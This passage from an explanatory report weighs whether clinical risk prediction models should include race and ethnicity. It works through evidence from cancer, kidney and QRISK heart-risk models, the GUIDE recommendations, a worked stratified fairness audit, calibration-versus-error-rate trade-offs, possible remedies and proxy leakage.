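| 40% | 7.5% | 7.8% | Everyone | Higher-risk group | 15 units, to the lower-risk group |
| 20% | 7.5% | 6.4% | No one | Higher-risk group | 9 units, to the higher-risk group |
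| 40% | 10% | 7.8% | No one | Higher-risk group | 8 units, to the higher-risk group |
| 40% | 4% | 7.8% | Everyone | Everyone | None |

If the higher-risk group makes up a fifth of 1,000 patients, the model without race leaves 200 people at 12% risk without a treatment they should have. At a treatment threshold of 4%, the models with and without race lead to the same decisions, so knowing race doesn't help.

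No group does worse on average with the race-aware model, but some individuals do. In the first row, about 30 of the 600 people in the lower-risk group will have a heart attack, and they would have received treatment under the race-blind model.

### What the proof takes for granted

The case for keeping race and ethnicity in depends on the doctor knowing the true risk in each group. Real models only estimate that risk, often from few minority patients, and a bad estimate can be worse than none, as the kidney multiplier was for Black patients in Britain. Manski and colleagues also cite research suggesting that doctors assess pain and heart risk less reliably in Black patients, but they favor improving doctors' knowledge over discarding information. That is the right long-term aim, but a doctor whose only race term is a bad one is better off without it for now.

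The predicted outcome must also be what matters for the patient's health, but many models instead predict the care recorded for a patient. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, a study of emergency departments, warns that including race may lower the predicted chance of admission for some groups. Staff decide whom to admit, so if they have admitted too few patients from one group, a model that predicts admission more accurately will repeat their mistake.

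The argument for including race and ethnicity assumes that one patient's care does not affect another's. Manski and colleagues consider this realistic for most noninfectious diseases. The assumption fails when treatment is scarce, as with donor kidneys, and a more accurate estimate can then make one group worse off even if total health improves.

Researchers and clinics also need to record race in the same way. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy, 2025), a later paper by the same three researchers, examines what happens when they do not. The team asked 955 American adults the federal government's new single question on race and ethnicity, and compared their answers with the ones they had given to the older pair of questions at least three months before. The answers differed for 12% of people.

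Suppose a study reports how common an illness is among people it calls White, and a clinic uses a narrower definition of White. If the study's rate is 20% and the clinic would classify a tenth of those people as something else, the rate among the clinic's White patients could be anywhere from 11%, if everyone in that tenth is ill, to 22%, if none of them is. In the survey, the same kind of calculation gives a range of 9% to 39% for the diabetes rate among people who were Hispanic under the new question. Their reported rate was 13.6%. These ranges are worst cases, and the actual error will usually be much smaller. But mismatches are common. Venkataramani and colleagues cite a study of 56 health care institutions that together used ten different schemes for recording race.

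The proof also defines success as the sum of patients' health. Someone who values equality between groups for its own sake can reject the conclusion without finding a mistake in the mathematics. Manski and colleagues use an invented treatment to show how putting equality first can make patients less healthy. Black patients do best at a dose of 4, with a health score of 8, and White patients do best at a dose of 2, with a score of 10. If everyone gets a dose of 2, Black patients' score falls to 4 and the gap grows from two points to six. A dose of 3.5 for everyone closes the gap, but both groups then score 7.75, which is lower than either scored at its own best dose.

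Manski and colleagues also consider an earlier period in which society can prevent illness, through medical care or through policies such as a higher minimum wage. They prove that, whatever society did then, the doctor's best choice now is to treat patients according to their current risk. This is a good reply to the worry that race-aware estimates accept the effects of racism, because doctors can campaign against the causes and still use accurate estimates in the clinic. However, the proof ends at treatment, so it does not cover predictions that change the data for the next model, as those of the old calculator for vaginal birth after cesarean may have done.

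### Two cancer models with and without race

After surgery for colorectal cancer, doctors can schedule follow-up tests according to how likely the cancer is to return. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients who had this surgery between 2008 and 2013 at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system with its own insurance plan. They built four models from the same clinical inputs, such as cancer stage and the number of affected lymph nodes. The first left race out. The second added race and let its effect vary with cancer stage. The third let race change the effect of every input, and the fourth was a set of separate models, one for each racial or ethnic group. They tested each model on patients whose records they had not used to fit it.

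The model without race had a perfect calibration slope of 1.00 overall, but among Black patients the slope was 1.51, so it underestimated the risk of those most likely to have a recurrence and overestimated the risk of those least likely. Adding race brought the slope for Black patients to 1.09. The table shows results at a decision threshold of 5%, which the researchers set low because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. False alarms are the share of patients without a recurrence whom the model flagged. Net benefit is the gain from correct interventions minus the harm from unnecessary ones, here as a percentage of the highest possible value.

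| Group | Recurrence within three years | Recurrences missed, without / with race | False alarms, without / with race | Net benefit, without / with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% / 7.9% | 69.1% / 64.1% | 62.7 / 60.4 |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% / 7.0% | 65.0% / 74.9% | 72.5 / 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% / 9.2% | 70.0% / 75.7% | 65.2 / 66.2 |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% / 1.6% | 64.4% / 81.9% | 65.7 / 67.5 |
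| All | 11.2% | 7.2% / 7.3% | 68.2% / 69.9% | 65.4 / 64.6 |

Without race, the model missed recurrences in Hispanic and Asian patients more than three times as often as in White patients. Adding race lowered the miss rate in every minority group and raised it among White patients, while the overall rate stayed the same. Some of these changes involve very few people. About 60 Asian patients had a recurrence, so the drop in their miss rate from 10.0% to 1.6% represents about five patients.

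Net benefit was higher without race for White patients, for Black patients and overall. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have scored 67.5, better than either model. These differences are small and could be due to chance, but they don't show that adding race led to better decisions. The calibration result for Black patients is firmer, because the margin of error around the race-blind model's slope excludes 1, the ideal value.

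Using race in more elaborate ways did not help. When Khor and colleagues let race change the effect of every input, the overall calibration slope fell to 0.83, and to 0.58 for Asian patients. The separate models were calibrated about as badly. Both approaches made the share of missed recurrences more equal between groups, but they missed slightly more overall. Khor and colleagues think the groups were probably too small. The proof that extra information cannot hurt applies to true risks, and 60 recurrences are too few to estimate a separate effect for every input.

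*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model performance* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used far more data. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a group of American mammography registries, has a model that estimates a woman's risk of advanced breast cancer over six years. Doctors can use it to decide whether she should have a mammogram every year or every two years, and whether she needs extra imaging. The researchers removed race from the model and refitted it using 3.3 million screening mammograms from 931,186 women aged 40 to 74, of whom 1,870 developed advanced cancer.

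Among women screened every year, the model without race had a ratio of predicted to actual advanced cancers of 0.61 for Black women, 1.28 for Asian women, 1.08 for White women and 0.97 for Hispanic women. Among women screened every two years, the ratio was 0.74 for Black women and 1.10 for Asian women. With race in the model, the ratio was 1.00 in every group. This is largely expected, because a model with a term for each group will almost automatically match each group's average on the data used to fit it. The 0.61 ratio is more informative because it means that age, weight, breast density, family history and past biopsies did not account for Black women's higher rate of advanced cancer, which was about twice that of White women.

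Kerlikowske and colleagues classed the quarter of women with the highest predicted risk as intermediate or high risk. With race in the model, this group included 75.3% of the Black women who developed advanced cancer, compared with 47.5% without race. Removing race raised the share for Asian women from 6.1% to 16.7%. But the consortium's data include many more advanced cancers among Black women than among Asian women, so the model with race identified more of these cancers in the two groups combined.

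Including race also flagged many more women who would never develop advanced cancer. With race, the model classed 58.5% of all Black women as intermediate or high risk, compared with 24.1% without it. On these figures, adding race flags about 340 more Black women in every 1,000, including one or two of the roughly five who would develop advanced cancer over six years of annual screening. Kerlikowske and colleagues did not assess the harms, but they cite research showing that annual screening leads to almost twice as many false positives and biopsies as screening every two years. Their study is strong evidence that removing race makes the risk estimates wrong, but it does not establish that the women flagged because of race would be better off.

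Similarly, Kerlikowske and colleagues cite a study in which removing race from a lung cancer model made more Hispanic and Asian people and fewer Black people eligible for screening.

### QRISK in Britain

England's health service uses QRISK, a calculator that estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. British guidance treats 10% or more as high risk. The developers added ethnicity in 2008. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) describes the third version, which uses nine ethnic categories, including separate ones for Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi, Black Caribbean and Black African people, and a deprivation score based on the patient's postcode.

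QRISK avoids one of the problems in the colorectal study, because its developers had enough patients to estimate risk in small groups. They used the records of 7.89 million people, including about 68,000 Black Caribbean people, whereas Khor and colleagues had 554 Black patients in all. But ethnicity was missing from more than a third of the QRISK records, and QRISK3 groups people with no recorded ethnicity with White people. According to *Survival Benefits of Statins for Primary Prevention*, leaving ethnicity out of the previous version would underestimate risk for Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi people and overestimate it for Black Caribbean people. An Indian patient with no recorded ethnicity is therefore likely to get an estimate that is too low.

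Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues described the newest version, QR4, in *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (2024). They developed it from the records of 9.98 million adults in England and tested it on 6.79 million across the United Kingdom. They kept self-reported ethnicity and estimated missing entries statistically instead of counting them as White. They also added predictors such as chronic lung disease, Down syndrome and, for women, pre-eclampsia. QR4 moved 2.6% of the English test group across the 10% threshold, nearly all of them downward. Its ability to rank people by risk still differed between ethnic groups. Among men, it did best for Chinese patients and worst for Caribbean patients.

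When the University of Oxford announced QR4, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidance for the health service, was recommending QRISK3. In March 2025, *QRISK4* (Haws and Nuttall, 2025), a guide for practice nurses, still described QR4 as on the horizon.

QRISK shows that a national health service can use ethnicity routinely, with finer categories than most American models have. It is weaker evidence that ethnicity improves the estimates. The developers compared QR4 with calculators that differ from it in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of including ethnicity.

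### A predictor need not be a cause

Supporters of including race argue that a predictor need only be associated with illness, so a race term does not have to treat race as biology, as opponents say it does. QRISK, for example, uses postcodes, though postcodes do not cause heart disease. Manski and colleagues quote a defense of FRAX, a fracture risk calculator with separate American versions for Black, White, Hispanic and Asian patients. Its defenders point out that people underreport how much they drink, yet reported drinking still predicts fractures. They also argue that accurate estimates help reveal unequal treatment, because researchers must know who was at risk to count the people who should have had a drug but did not.

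Comparing countries supports this reply. The older American heart calculator gave Black patients a higher risk than others with the same entries, whereas the British one gives Black Caribbean people a lower estimate because of their ethnicity. A fixed biological effect of being Black would not easily explain both results, although the two calculators have different inputs and the populations differ in ancestry. Each term more likely reflects the circumstances of the people in its own data, so it can become inaccurate as those circumstances change. QRISK's developers dealt with this by updating the previous version every year.

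A model can make useful predictions and still mislead the people who use it. In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, David Jones, a co-author of the 2020 article that began the dispute, said that using race in medicine sets a "pernicious precedent" and encourages people to think that race is real. If he is right, the harm extends beyond the patients the model serves, and the proof doesn't account for it. The harm would also be hard to weigh against missed cancers, because nobody in that exchange quantified it.

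Manski and Mullahy told The EDU Ledger that they see the need for race as temporary, and that doctors could drop it once they can measure what it stands in for, such as exposure to pollution. Under their proof, race adds nothing to a model once it no longer changes the estimated risk. They accept that this has already happened in estimates of kidney function that use cystatin C.

In 2022, the developers of a calculator for urinary infections in young children replaced race with the child's history of infection and the length of the fever. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, compared the likely results of the decisions each version led to. The new version changed the advice on taking a urine sample by catheter for 34 of 112 Black children, mostly toward taking one, and for 43 of 180 other children, mostly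 away from it. The expected result for the children, on a scale where higher is better, was almost the same with race (0.9504) as without it (0.9499). But with only 292 children and a scale based on the cost of care, the comparison could easily have missed a small loss from removing race.

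## The case for judging a model by its results in each group

Rules for and against using race have both produced bad models. The kidney equation's race multiplier made estimates for Black patients in Britain far too high, and the breast cancer model without race predicted far too few advanced cancers among Black women. People who hold the third view conclude that no rule about inputs can guarantee fair results. They want developers and hospitals to measure how a model performs in each racial and ethnic group, and to decide model by model whether to include race.

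A rule about inputs would also leave most tools unexamined. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* reports that 1.9% of the clinical decision instruments on MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, use race or ethnicity as a predictor. A hospital that stopped using those would still not know whether any of the other 98% underestimate risk in some groups.

Supporters of this view disagree about what a hospital may do when a check shows that a model works poorly for one group. Some would still keep race out of the inputs and hold it separately for auditing. A doctor then never gets a different answer because of the race a patient reported, and the model still works for patients whose race nobody recorded. But sometimes no other input corrects the error, as in the breast cancer model. A hospital that always bars race would then knowingly keep making the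 error until someone found a better predictor.

Others would include race in a model when the check shows that it helps. They could correct the breast cancer model immediately, but they have to say how much improvement justifies including race.

### When race may enter: the GUIDE recommendations

The most detailed attempt to set a standard is *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, by Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, published in 2024. A panel of 14 experts in medicine, statistics, ethics, law and related fields met online five times between November 2020 and November 2021. They voted anonymously on each proposed statement, which passed if at least 75% of voters agreed. The organizers also held two focus groups with patients. The panel ended up with 31 items.

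The panel agrees with the main objections to race terms, but it declined to recommend removing race from every model because leaving it out can also harm patients of color.

Much of the panel's advice depends on what the patient wants from the estimate. A man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy wants an accurate estimate, because one that is too high may lead to a needless biopsy and one that is too low may leave a cancer undetected. The panel calls such decisions non-polar. In a polar decision, the patient wants a favorable score whether or not it is accurate, because it gives access to something scarce, such as a donor organ or, during the COVID-19 pandemic, an antiviral drug.

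For non-polar decisions, the panel would allow race only if its effect on the prediction is statistically robust, independent of other facts a doctor can find out, and large enough to change the decision for some patients. Race fails this test in the kidney equation once a laboratory measures cystatin C, because race then adds nothing. In the colorectal cancer model, adding race corrected the calibration for Black patients but hardly changed net benefit, so people could reasonably disagree about whether race passes.

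For polar decisions, the panel would include race mainly if doing so reduces disparities. Its example is a lifestyle program for the quarter of prediabetes patients at highest risk of diabetes. When researchers fitted a model to more than a million patients, Black patients made up 31% of that quarter if the model left out race and 51% if it included race. Here including race both improves accuracy and directs more help to the group with more illness. If including race improved accuracy but gave a disadvantaged group lower priority, the panel's rule would favor leaving race out and accepting a less accurate model.

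Other items apply whether or not a model uses race. Developers should report performance by group as well as overall, look for ways to fix the problem when a model does badly in one group, and warn users about the model's limits. If a model uses race, clinicians or health systems should tell patients. The panel regrets that the developers of some recent race-free calculators did not report calibration by group.

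GUIDE doesn't specify how large the effect of race must be, and the panel expects the right level to differ between decisions, so two hospitals could follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The panel also concedes that a non-polar decision can become polar when supplies run short, and that its advice reflects American conditions.

### Race at each stage of a model's life

*Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Were, 2025) is broader and less detailed. It lists "points to consider" at six stages of a model's life (purpose, population, data, development, validation and deployment). Early on, developers should ask what race stands for in the model and whether its categories mean the same thing wherever doctors will use the model. Later, they should choose a fairness measure that fits the decision and try to build one model that serves every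 group. If that model loses too much accuracy in some group, they should consider separate models.

Before launch, the hospital should run the model on its own patients without showing staff the results (silent mode), and have outsiders audit it. After launch, staff should watch for changes in performance and update the model or stop using it if necessary.

Were's general rule is to include race only when it can make the model fairer and the developers clearly understand what it represents. The GUIDE panel does not ask developers to know the cause, so the heart surgeons who kept race in their risk calculator without knowing the mechanism might satisfy GUIDE but would fail Were's test.

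Many hospitals buy their models and cannot choose the inputs. For these hospitals, *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) provides a checklist for auditing a model before purchase, sample contract clauses, and criteria for keeping race as a variable. A hospital's power to demand results for each group is probably greatest before it signs the contract.

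### A stratified evaluation, worked through

Suppose a hospital wants to use a race-blind model to estimate each diabetes patient's risk of a serious complication within five years, and to offer extra care to anyone whose risk is 10% or more. Staff should decide which groups and measures to compare before they see any results, because with enough comparisons some gap will appear by chance.

Judging a model by its results in each group requires choosing the groups. Broad categories can hide errors, as the single category "Asian" did with the heart-risk equations. Narrow categories may contain too few patients, and poor race records can put people in the wrong group. Any choice of groups may leave some unfairness undetected. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites earlier work showing that an audit of a few groups can miss problems in others.

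Next, staff define the outcome and ask whether the records capture it equally well in each group. They base the threshold, here 10%, on the decision the model will guide. Then they choose performance measures. Ladin and colleagues recommend comparing groups by calibration, because differences in how common an illness is distort sensitivity but not calibration. Sensitivity and net benefit are still worth computing because they describe what happens to patients at the threshold.

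The hospital tests the model on 5,000 past patients. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which allow for chance.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Complications that occurred | 400 | 150 | 550 |
| Complications the model predicted | 420 | 105 | 525 |
| Predicted ÷ observed | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Average predicted risk | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
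| Observed rate | 10.0% (9.1–10.9) | 15.0% (12.8–17.2) | 11.0% (10.1–11.9) |
| Complications caught at the 10% threshold | 280 | 84 | 364 |
| Sensitivity | 70% (65–74) | 56% (48–64) | 66% (62–70) |

The model predicts 525 complications in total and 550 occur, a difference that chance could easily produce. But it gives both groups the same average risk, 10.5%, although complications are 50% more common in group B than in group A. In group B, it predicts 105 complications and 150 occur. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that gap, because 10.5% is well below the interval for the group's observed rate.

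The model also catches a smaller share of group B's complications, with a sensitivity gap of 14 points (interval about 5 to 23). The interval is wide because group B had only 150 complications. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a software pipeline for such audits, explains that the number of people with the outcome in the smaller group limits how precisely anyone can measure a gap in sensitivity.

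To calculate net benefit, staff also need to count false alarms. Suppose the model flags 900 patients in group A and 180 in group B who never have a complication. A 10% threshold implies that nine false alarms cancel out one caught complication. Net benefit is then 280 − 900/9 = 180 in group A, or 45 per 1,000 patients, and 84 − 180/9 = 64 per 1,000 in group B.

Group B scores higher because it has more complications to catch, even though the model serves it worse. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) points out that ordinary net benefit gives treating nobody a score of zero in every group, however sick the group is. It proposes weighting net benefit by the share of harm that treatment prevents, then adding the share of patients who would have stayed well without treatment. If extra care prevents half the harm of a complication,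 group A scores 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.045 = 0.92 and group B scores 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.064 = 0.88. Ordinary net benefit is still useful for comparing two versions of a model within one group.

### Why a calibrated model cannot also equalize error rates

A gap in sensitivity does not by itself show that a model is biased. Ladin and colleagues simulated two million patients in two groups and tested the formula that had generated the outcomes, so its predicted risks were correct for everyone. The outcome occurred in 7.1% of the first group and 13.0% of the second. At a threshold of 10%, sensitivity was 42% in the first group and 78% in the second, while specificity was 81% and 46%. When illness is more common in a group, more of its members have predicted risks above any given threshold, including many who will stay well.

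Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is general. They were responding to a dispute over a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics had shown that the tool's errors fell more heavily on Black defendants, while defenders had shown that it was equally well calibrated for Black and White defendants.

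The core of the proof is short. Let p be the share of a group that has the outcome. Let x be the average predicted risk among people who have the outcome, and y the average among people who do not. In a calibrated model, the average prediction for the whole group equals p, so

p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, which rearranges to y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p).

Suppose x and y are the same in two groups, meaning the model is equally good at recognizing sick people in both and equally good at recognizing healthy people. Then the left side is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, and the groups must have the same outcome rate. The only exception is a perfect model, which gives every sick person a predicted risk of 100% and every healthy person 0%.

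The hospital's outcome rates are 10% in group A and 15% in group B. If people who go on to have a complication get an average estimate of 30% in both groups, calibration requires the average estimate among people who stay well to be 7.8% in group A and 12.4% in group B. A model could make these two averages equal only if its risk estimates were wrong for at least one group. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the groups' rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* lists similar later results, including one showing that equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration.

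An auditor therefore has to choose which measure to prioritize. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal sensitivity may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look, whereas a score that a doctor compares with a single threshold is unusable without calibration. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk*, agree that the choice depends on the clinical use, and they focus on calibration. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* recommends that everyone involved state such trade-offs explicitly.

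In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show how equalizing error rates between groups can harm patients in both. They used age, body mass index and race to estimate diabetes risk in a sample of 18,000 American adults, and took 1.5% as the risk above which screening does more good than harm. With that threshold for everyone, screening misses 1.7% of White patients who have diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients who have it. Doctors could bring both figures to 0.7% by screening White patients from a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients from 2.5%. But they would then screen some White patients for whom screening does more harm than good, and skip Asian patients at 2% risk who would benefit. Screening the same share of each group requires almost the same pair of thresholds and does similar harm.

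The argument depends on the risk estimates being right. If the data undercount cases in one group, a lower threshold for that group might lead to better decisions.

Improving one measure may leave patients no better off. When developers removed race from the urinary infection calculator for young children, Anderson and colleagues found that the difference in sensitivity between Black and other children shrank from about 44 percentage points to 14, though both figures are rough because the test group was small. The children's expected outcomes hardly changed. A hospital that audited only sensitivity would have judged the new version clearly better.

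In the worked example, complications are more common in group B, so sensitivity should be higher there if the model were equally good in both groups. The difference in outcome rates therefore cannot explain group B's low sensitivity. Poor calibration is part of the reason, but the model may also be worse at telling which group B patients are at risk.

### Finding the cause of a gap

The pattern of errors can suggest their cause. If the estimates for group B are too low by the same proportion at every level of risk, the model probably lacks a predictor that raises risk throughout the group. If the errors are concentrated among patients with few past visits, the problem is more likely to be the records. The *KAISEN* pipeline also computes each group's largest calibration error, because the average error can be small even when the model fails badly in some range of scores.

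A measurement may also be at fault. Were cites pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen. They work less well for Black patients, largely because the makers relied on data from mostly White patients. Any model that uses those readings takes in the error.

Differences between groups sometimes have causes outside the model. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness*, warn against treating every difference as bias. Studies in Singapore found worse breast cancer outcomes among Malay women than among other women. Further research traced this to delayed diagnosis, because Malay women were more hesitant, for cultural reasons, to seek examination and treatment. Adjusting a model until its results looked equal would not have shortened that delay, but outreach might.

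Liu and colleagues also point out that in a large enough sample even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Clinicians therefore have to judge whether a difference is big enough to matter.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | When it fits | Does the doctor need to know the patient's race? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better predictors | The model lacks a cause of illness that is more common in one group | No | The data may not exist yet |
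| New outcome label | The recorded outcome misses illness in one group | No | Developers must retrain the model, and may have no better label |
| Group recalibration | The estimates are off by a steady amount and nobody knows why | Yes | Everyone in the group gets the same correction |
| Group thresholds | The hospital cannot correct the score, or wants equal sensitivity | Yes | Patients at the same risk may get different care |
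| Withdrawal | No remedy works and the model does more harm than good | No | Patients whom the model served well lose it |

Better predictors are usually the best answer, because they correct the estimate for each patient without using race. Cystatin C did this for kidney function. In a study that Were describes, a model of deaths in hospital predicted better for Black patients after researchers added social data such as income, language and education.

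Simply adding more records is less reliable. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive care data, recommends choosing new sources that correct the gap between a group's average outcome and the model's average prediction for that group. It found that recalibration did not guarantee an improvement unless researchers also chose the data with fairness in mind.

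Group recalibration is quicker. In the example, the hospital could multiply every estimate in group B by 150/105, or about 1.43, to match the predicted total to the observed one. A patient with an estimate of 7% would now be at 10% and qualify for extra care. Suppose 153 more patients in group B cross the threshold, 18 of whom would have had a complication. Sensitivity rises from 56% to 68%. Net benefit rises by 18 − 135/9 = 3 per 1,000 patients, but with so few events the interval runs from a loss of about 6 to a gain of about 12. The estimates are much more accurate, but the hospital couldn't be sure that the correction improved decisions.

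Recalibrating by group also makes race an input, even if the developers left it out of the model. Someone has to look up the patient's race to know whether to apply the 1.43, so it is a race adjustment of the same kind as the kidney equation's 1.159. People who want race used only to check a model's results cannot accept this remedy, and people who would allow race as an input when it helps have to defend it as they would any other race term.

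Instead of correcting the estimates, the hospital could lower the threshold for group B to 7%. It would offer care to exactly the same patients, but it would still be using race, and doctors would be quoting a risk they know is too low. Lowering the threshold to 7% for everyone would avoid using race, but the hospital would also offer extra care to many people in group A whose risk is too low to justify it.

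Developers can also build fairness into training by penalizing the model for doing badly in its worst-served group. The survey *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes a 2022 study in which Pfohl and colleagues tried this on models that predict heart disease and guide statin treatment. The approach typically did not improve performance or net benefit compared with ordinary training followed by adjusted thresholds.

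The effect of withdrawing the model depends on what doctors would do without it. In the example, offering extra care to everyone in group B would give a net benefit of about 56 per 1,000 patients, and offering it to no one would give zero. The faulty model gives 64, so group B is better off with it than with either policy. Without the model, group A would lose its entire net benefit of 45 per 1,000. Were endorses the principle that a model should level up rather than down, which counts against withdrawing one that helps both groups, even if unequally.

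### Repeating the check after deployment

A model that passes its audit can fail later as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Using the model can also change the outcomes it is judged against. If the patients it flags receive extra care that prevents complications, they will have fewer than predicted, and the model will appear to overestimate risk, particularly in a group that received more of the care. GUIDE calls for continuous auditing of models that allocate resources, and *KAISEN* includes monitoring that triggers a new audit.

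Some health systems already check their own models. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, by Gupta, Sasaki and Crase, describes how UC Davis Health in California examined a population health model by race and by neighborhood and found that its ability to rank patients by risk varied among demographic groups.

A serious objection to the third view is that measuring results by group takes data, statisticians and time, whereas anyone can tell whether race is among a model's inputs. According to Were, institutions serving disadvantaged patients are less likely to be able to monitor their models, so audits may be least likely where patients would gain most from them. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small health systems and for safety-net systems, which treat many poor and uninsured patients.

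### A trial of using race only for checking and weighting

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, tested a version of the approach that keeps race out of the inputs. They used public records of 101,766 hospital stays by American patients with diabetes to predict who would return within 30 days. Their baseline was a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The revised model also took into account which entries were missing from a record, and gave more weight in training to records from racial groups that were underrepresented relative to a target population. The researchers audited both models by race, which neither model took as an input.

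The models were tested on 20,203 stays held out of training, and 11.2% of those stays led to a readmission. The models flagged patients whose predicted risk was 50% or more.

| Measure | Baseline | Revised model | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, the chance that a readmitted patient scores above one who was not | 0.648 | 0.640 | Baseline, slightly |
| Brier score, the average squared error of the estimates (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.213 | Revised |
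| Largest gap between racial groups in the share flagged | 20.6 points | 12.4 points | Revised |
| Lowest group's sensitivity as a share of the highest group's | 44% | 29% | Baseline |

The revised model flagged patients at more similar rates across racial groups, but its sensitivity differed more between them. The sensitivity figures are very uncertain, with intervals of 22% to 69% for the baseline and 10% to 55% for the revised model, because some groups had few readmissions. The researchers changed the weights and the missing-data indicators at the same time, so they cannot tell which caused the differences. On a second dataset of synthetic Medicare claims, the gap in the share of patients flagged was 69 percentage points with the baseline and 73 with the revised model. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An report that this analysis did not reproduce an earlier manuscript's claim to have improved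 both accuracy and fairness at once.

Neither model's estimates were good enough to use. Predicting 11.2% for every patient would have produced a Brier score of about 0.10, less than half that of either model. The models probably did worse because the researchers trained them as if readmissions and non-readmissions were equally common, which inflates the predicted risks. In the revised model, the calibration slope, which should be 1, ranged from 1.48 to 3.90 across groups. The overall score had improved, and only the breakdown by group showed how uneven the errors were.

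Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An did not fit a version of their model with race as an input, so their study does not show whether that would have worked better than using race only for weighting and checks.

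## Whether removing the race variable removes race from the model

Neither of Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An's readmission models took race as an input, yet the baseline model flagged some racial groups far more often than others. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in illness, and some may be proxy leakage, in which other inputs carry information about race into the predictions.

### How a race-blind model averages over race

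A race-blind model estimates the average outcome among past patients who had the same inputs. If those patients came from groups with different risks, the average depends on the mix. With two groups, A and B, a model trained on enough data predicts

P(A given the other inputs) × risk in A + P(B given the other inputs) × risk in B.

Suppose the risk is 12% in group A and 5% in group B for patients who are alike in everything that affects the disease. If a patient's other data imply a 90% chance of belonging to group A, a model without race as an input estimates the risk as 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 5% = 11.3%. For a patient with a 10% chance, the estimate is 5.7%. The first estimate is about twice the second, even though the two records may differ only in something with no bearing on the disease, such as the language the patient speaks at home.

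How much a model still reflects race after the race variable is removed depends on how well the other inputs identify race. The table assumes groups of equal size and a yes-or-no proxy that identifies the correct group for some share of patients.

| Patients whose group the proxy gets right | Average estimate in A (true risk 12%) | Average estimate in B (true risk 5%) | Share of the 7-point gap that survives |
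|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 8.5% | 8.5% | 0% |
| 60% | 8.6% | 8.4% | 4% |
| 75% | 9.4% | 7.6% | 25% |
| 90% | 10.7% | 6.3% | 64% |
| 100% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The stronger the proxies, the less it matters whether race is an input. With a perfect proxy, deleting race changes nobody's estimate, so race influences the predictions as much as before. If the proxy is useless, deleting race removes its influence, but the model then underestimates group A's risk by 3.5 points. So when the groups' risks differ for reasons that the other inputs miss, removing race's influence completely makes the model less accurate.

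This helps to explain why removing race has affected models so differently. Without race, the kidney equation has only age, sex and creatinine, which are weak proxies for race, so deleting the multiplier left a large error. The breast cancer model without race predicted far too few advanced cancers among Black women, so its remaining inputs cannot have carried much of the information that race had provided. A model that uses a patient's whole record has far more inputs that could act as proxies for race.

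Leakage also spreads the remaining error unevenly. When the proxy is right for 90% of patients, nine out of ten people in group A get an estimate of 11.3%, which is nearly correct. The tenth, whose record looks unlike the rest of the group's, gets 5.7%. That is less than half the true risk, and this person would miss a treatment offered from 7.5% risk.

### Three questions that need separate tests

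If the risk were 12% in both groups, the weighted average would be 12% for everyone, no matter how well the other inputs predicted race. A model can therefore have access to race without using it. Using race also doesn't necessarily harm anyone, since it produces the better estimates in the lower rows of the table. Whether a model has access to race, whether it uses race, and whether that use causes harm are separate questions.

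Researchers test whether race can be predicted from a disease model's inputs by training a second model on those inputs, or on the internal features the disease model computes from them, and checking how well it predicts recorded race in new patients. They usually report the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen member of a group scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the yes-or-no proxy in the table, the AUC equals the share in the left-hand column.

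A model's outputs depend on race if changing the information about race, and nothing else, changes the prediction. This is easy to test when a note names the patient's race, but hard with an X-ray or a list of blood results, where the information about race is not in any one place.

To tell whether the information about race in a model leaves anyone worse off, researchers need to evaluate the model separately for each group, preferably both with and without that information, because a gap between groups can have many other causes.

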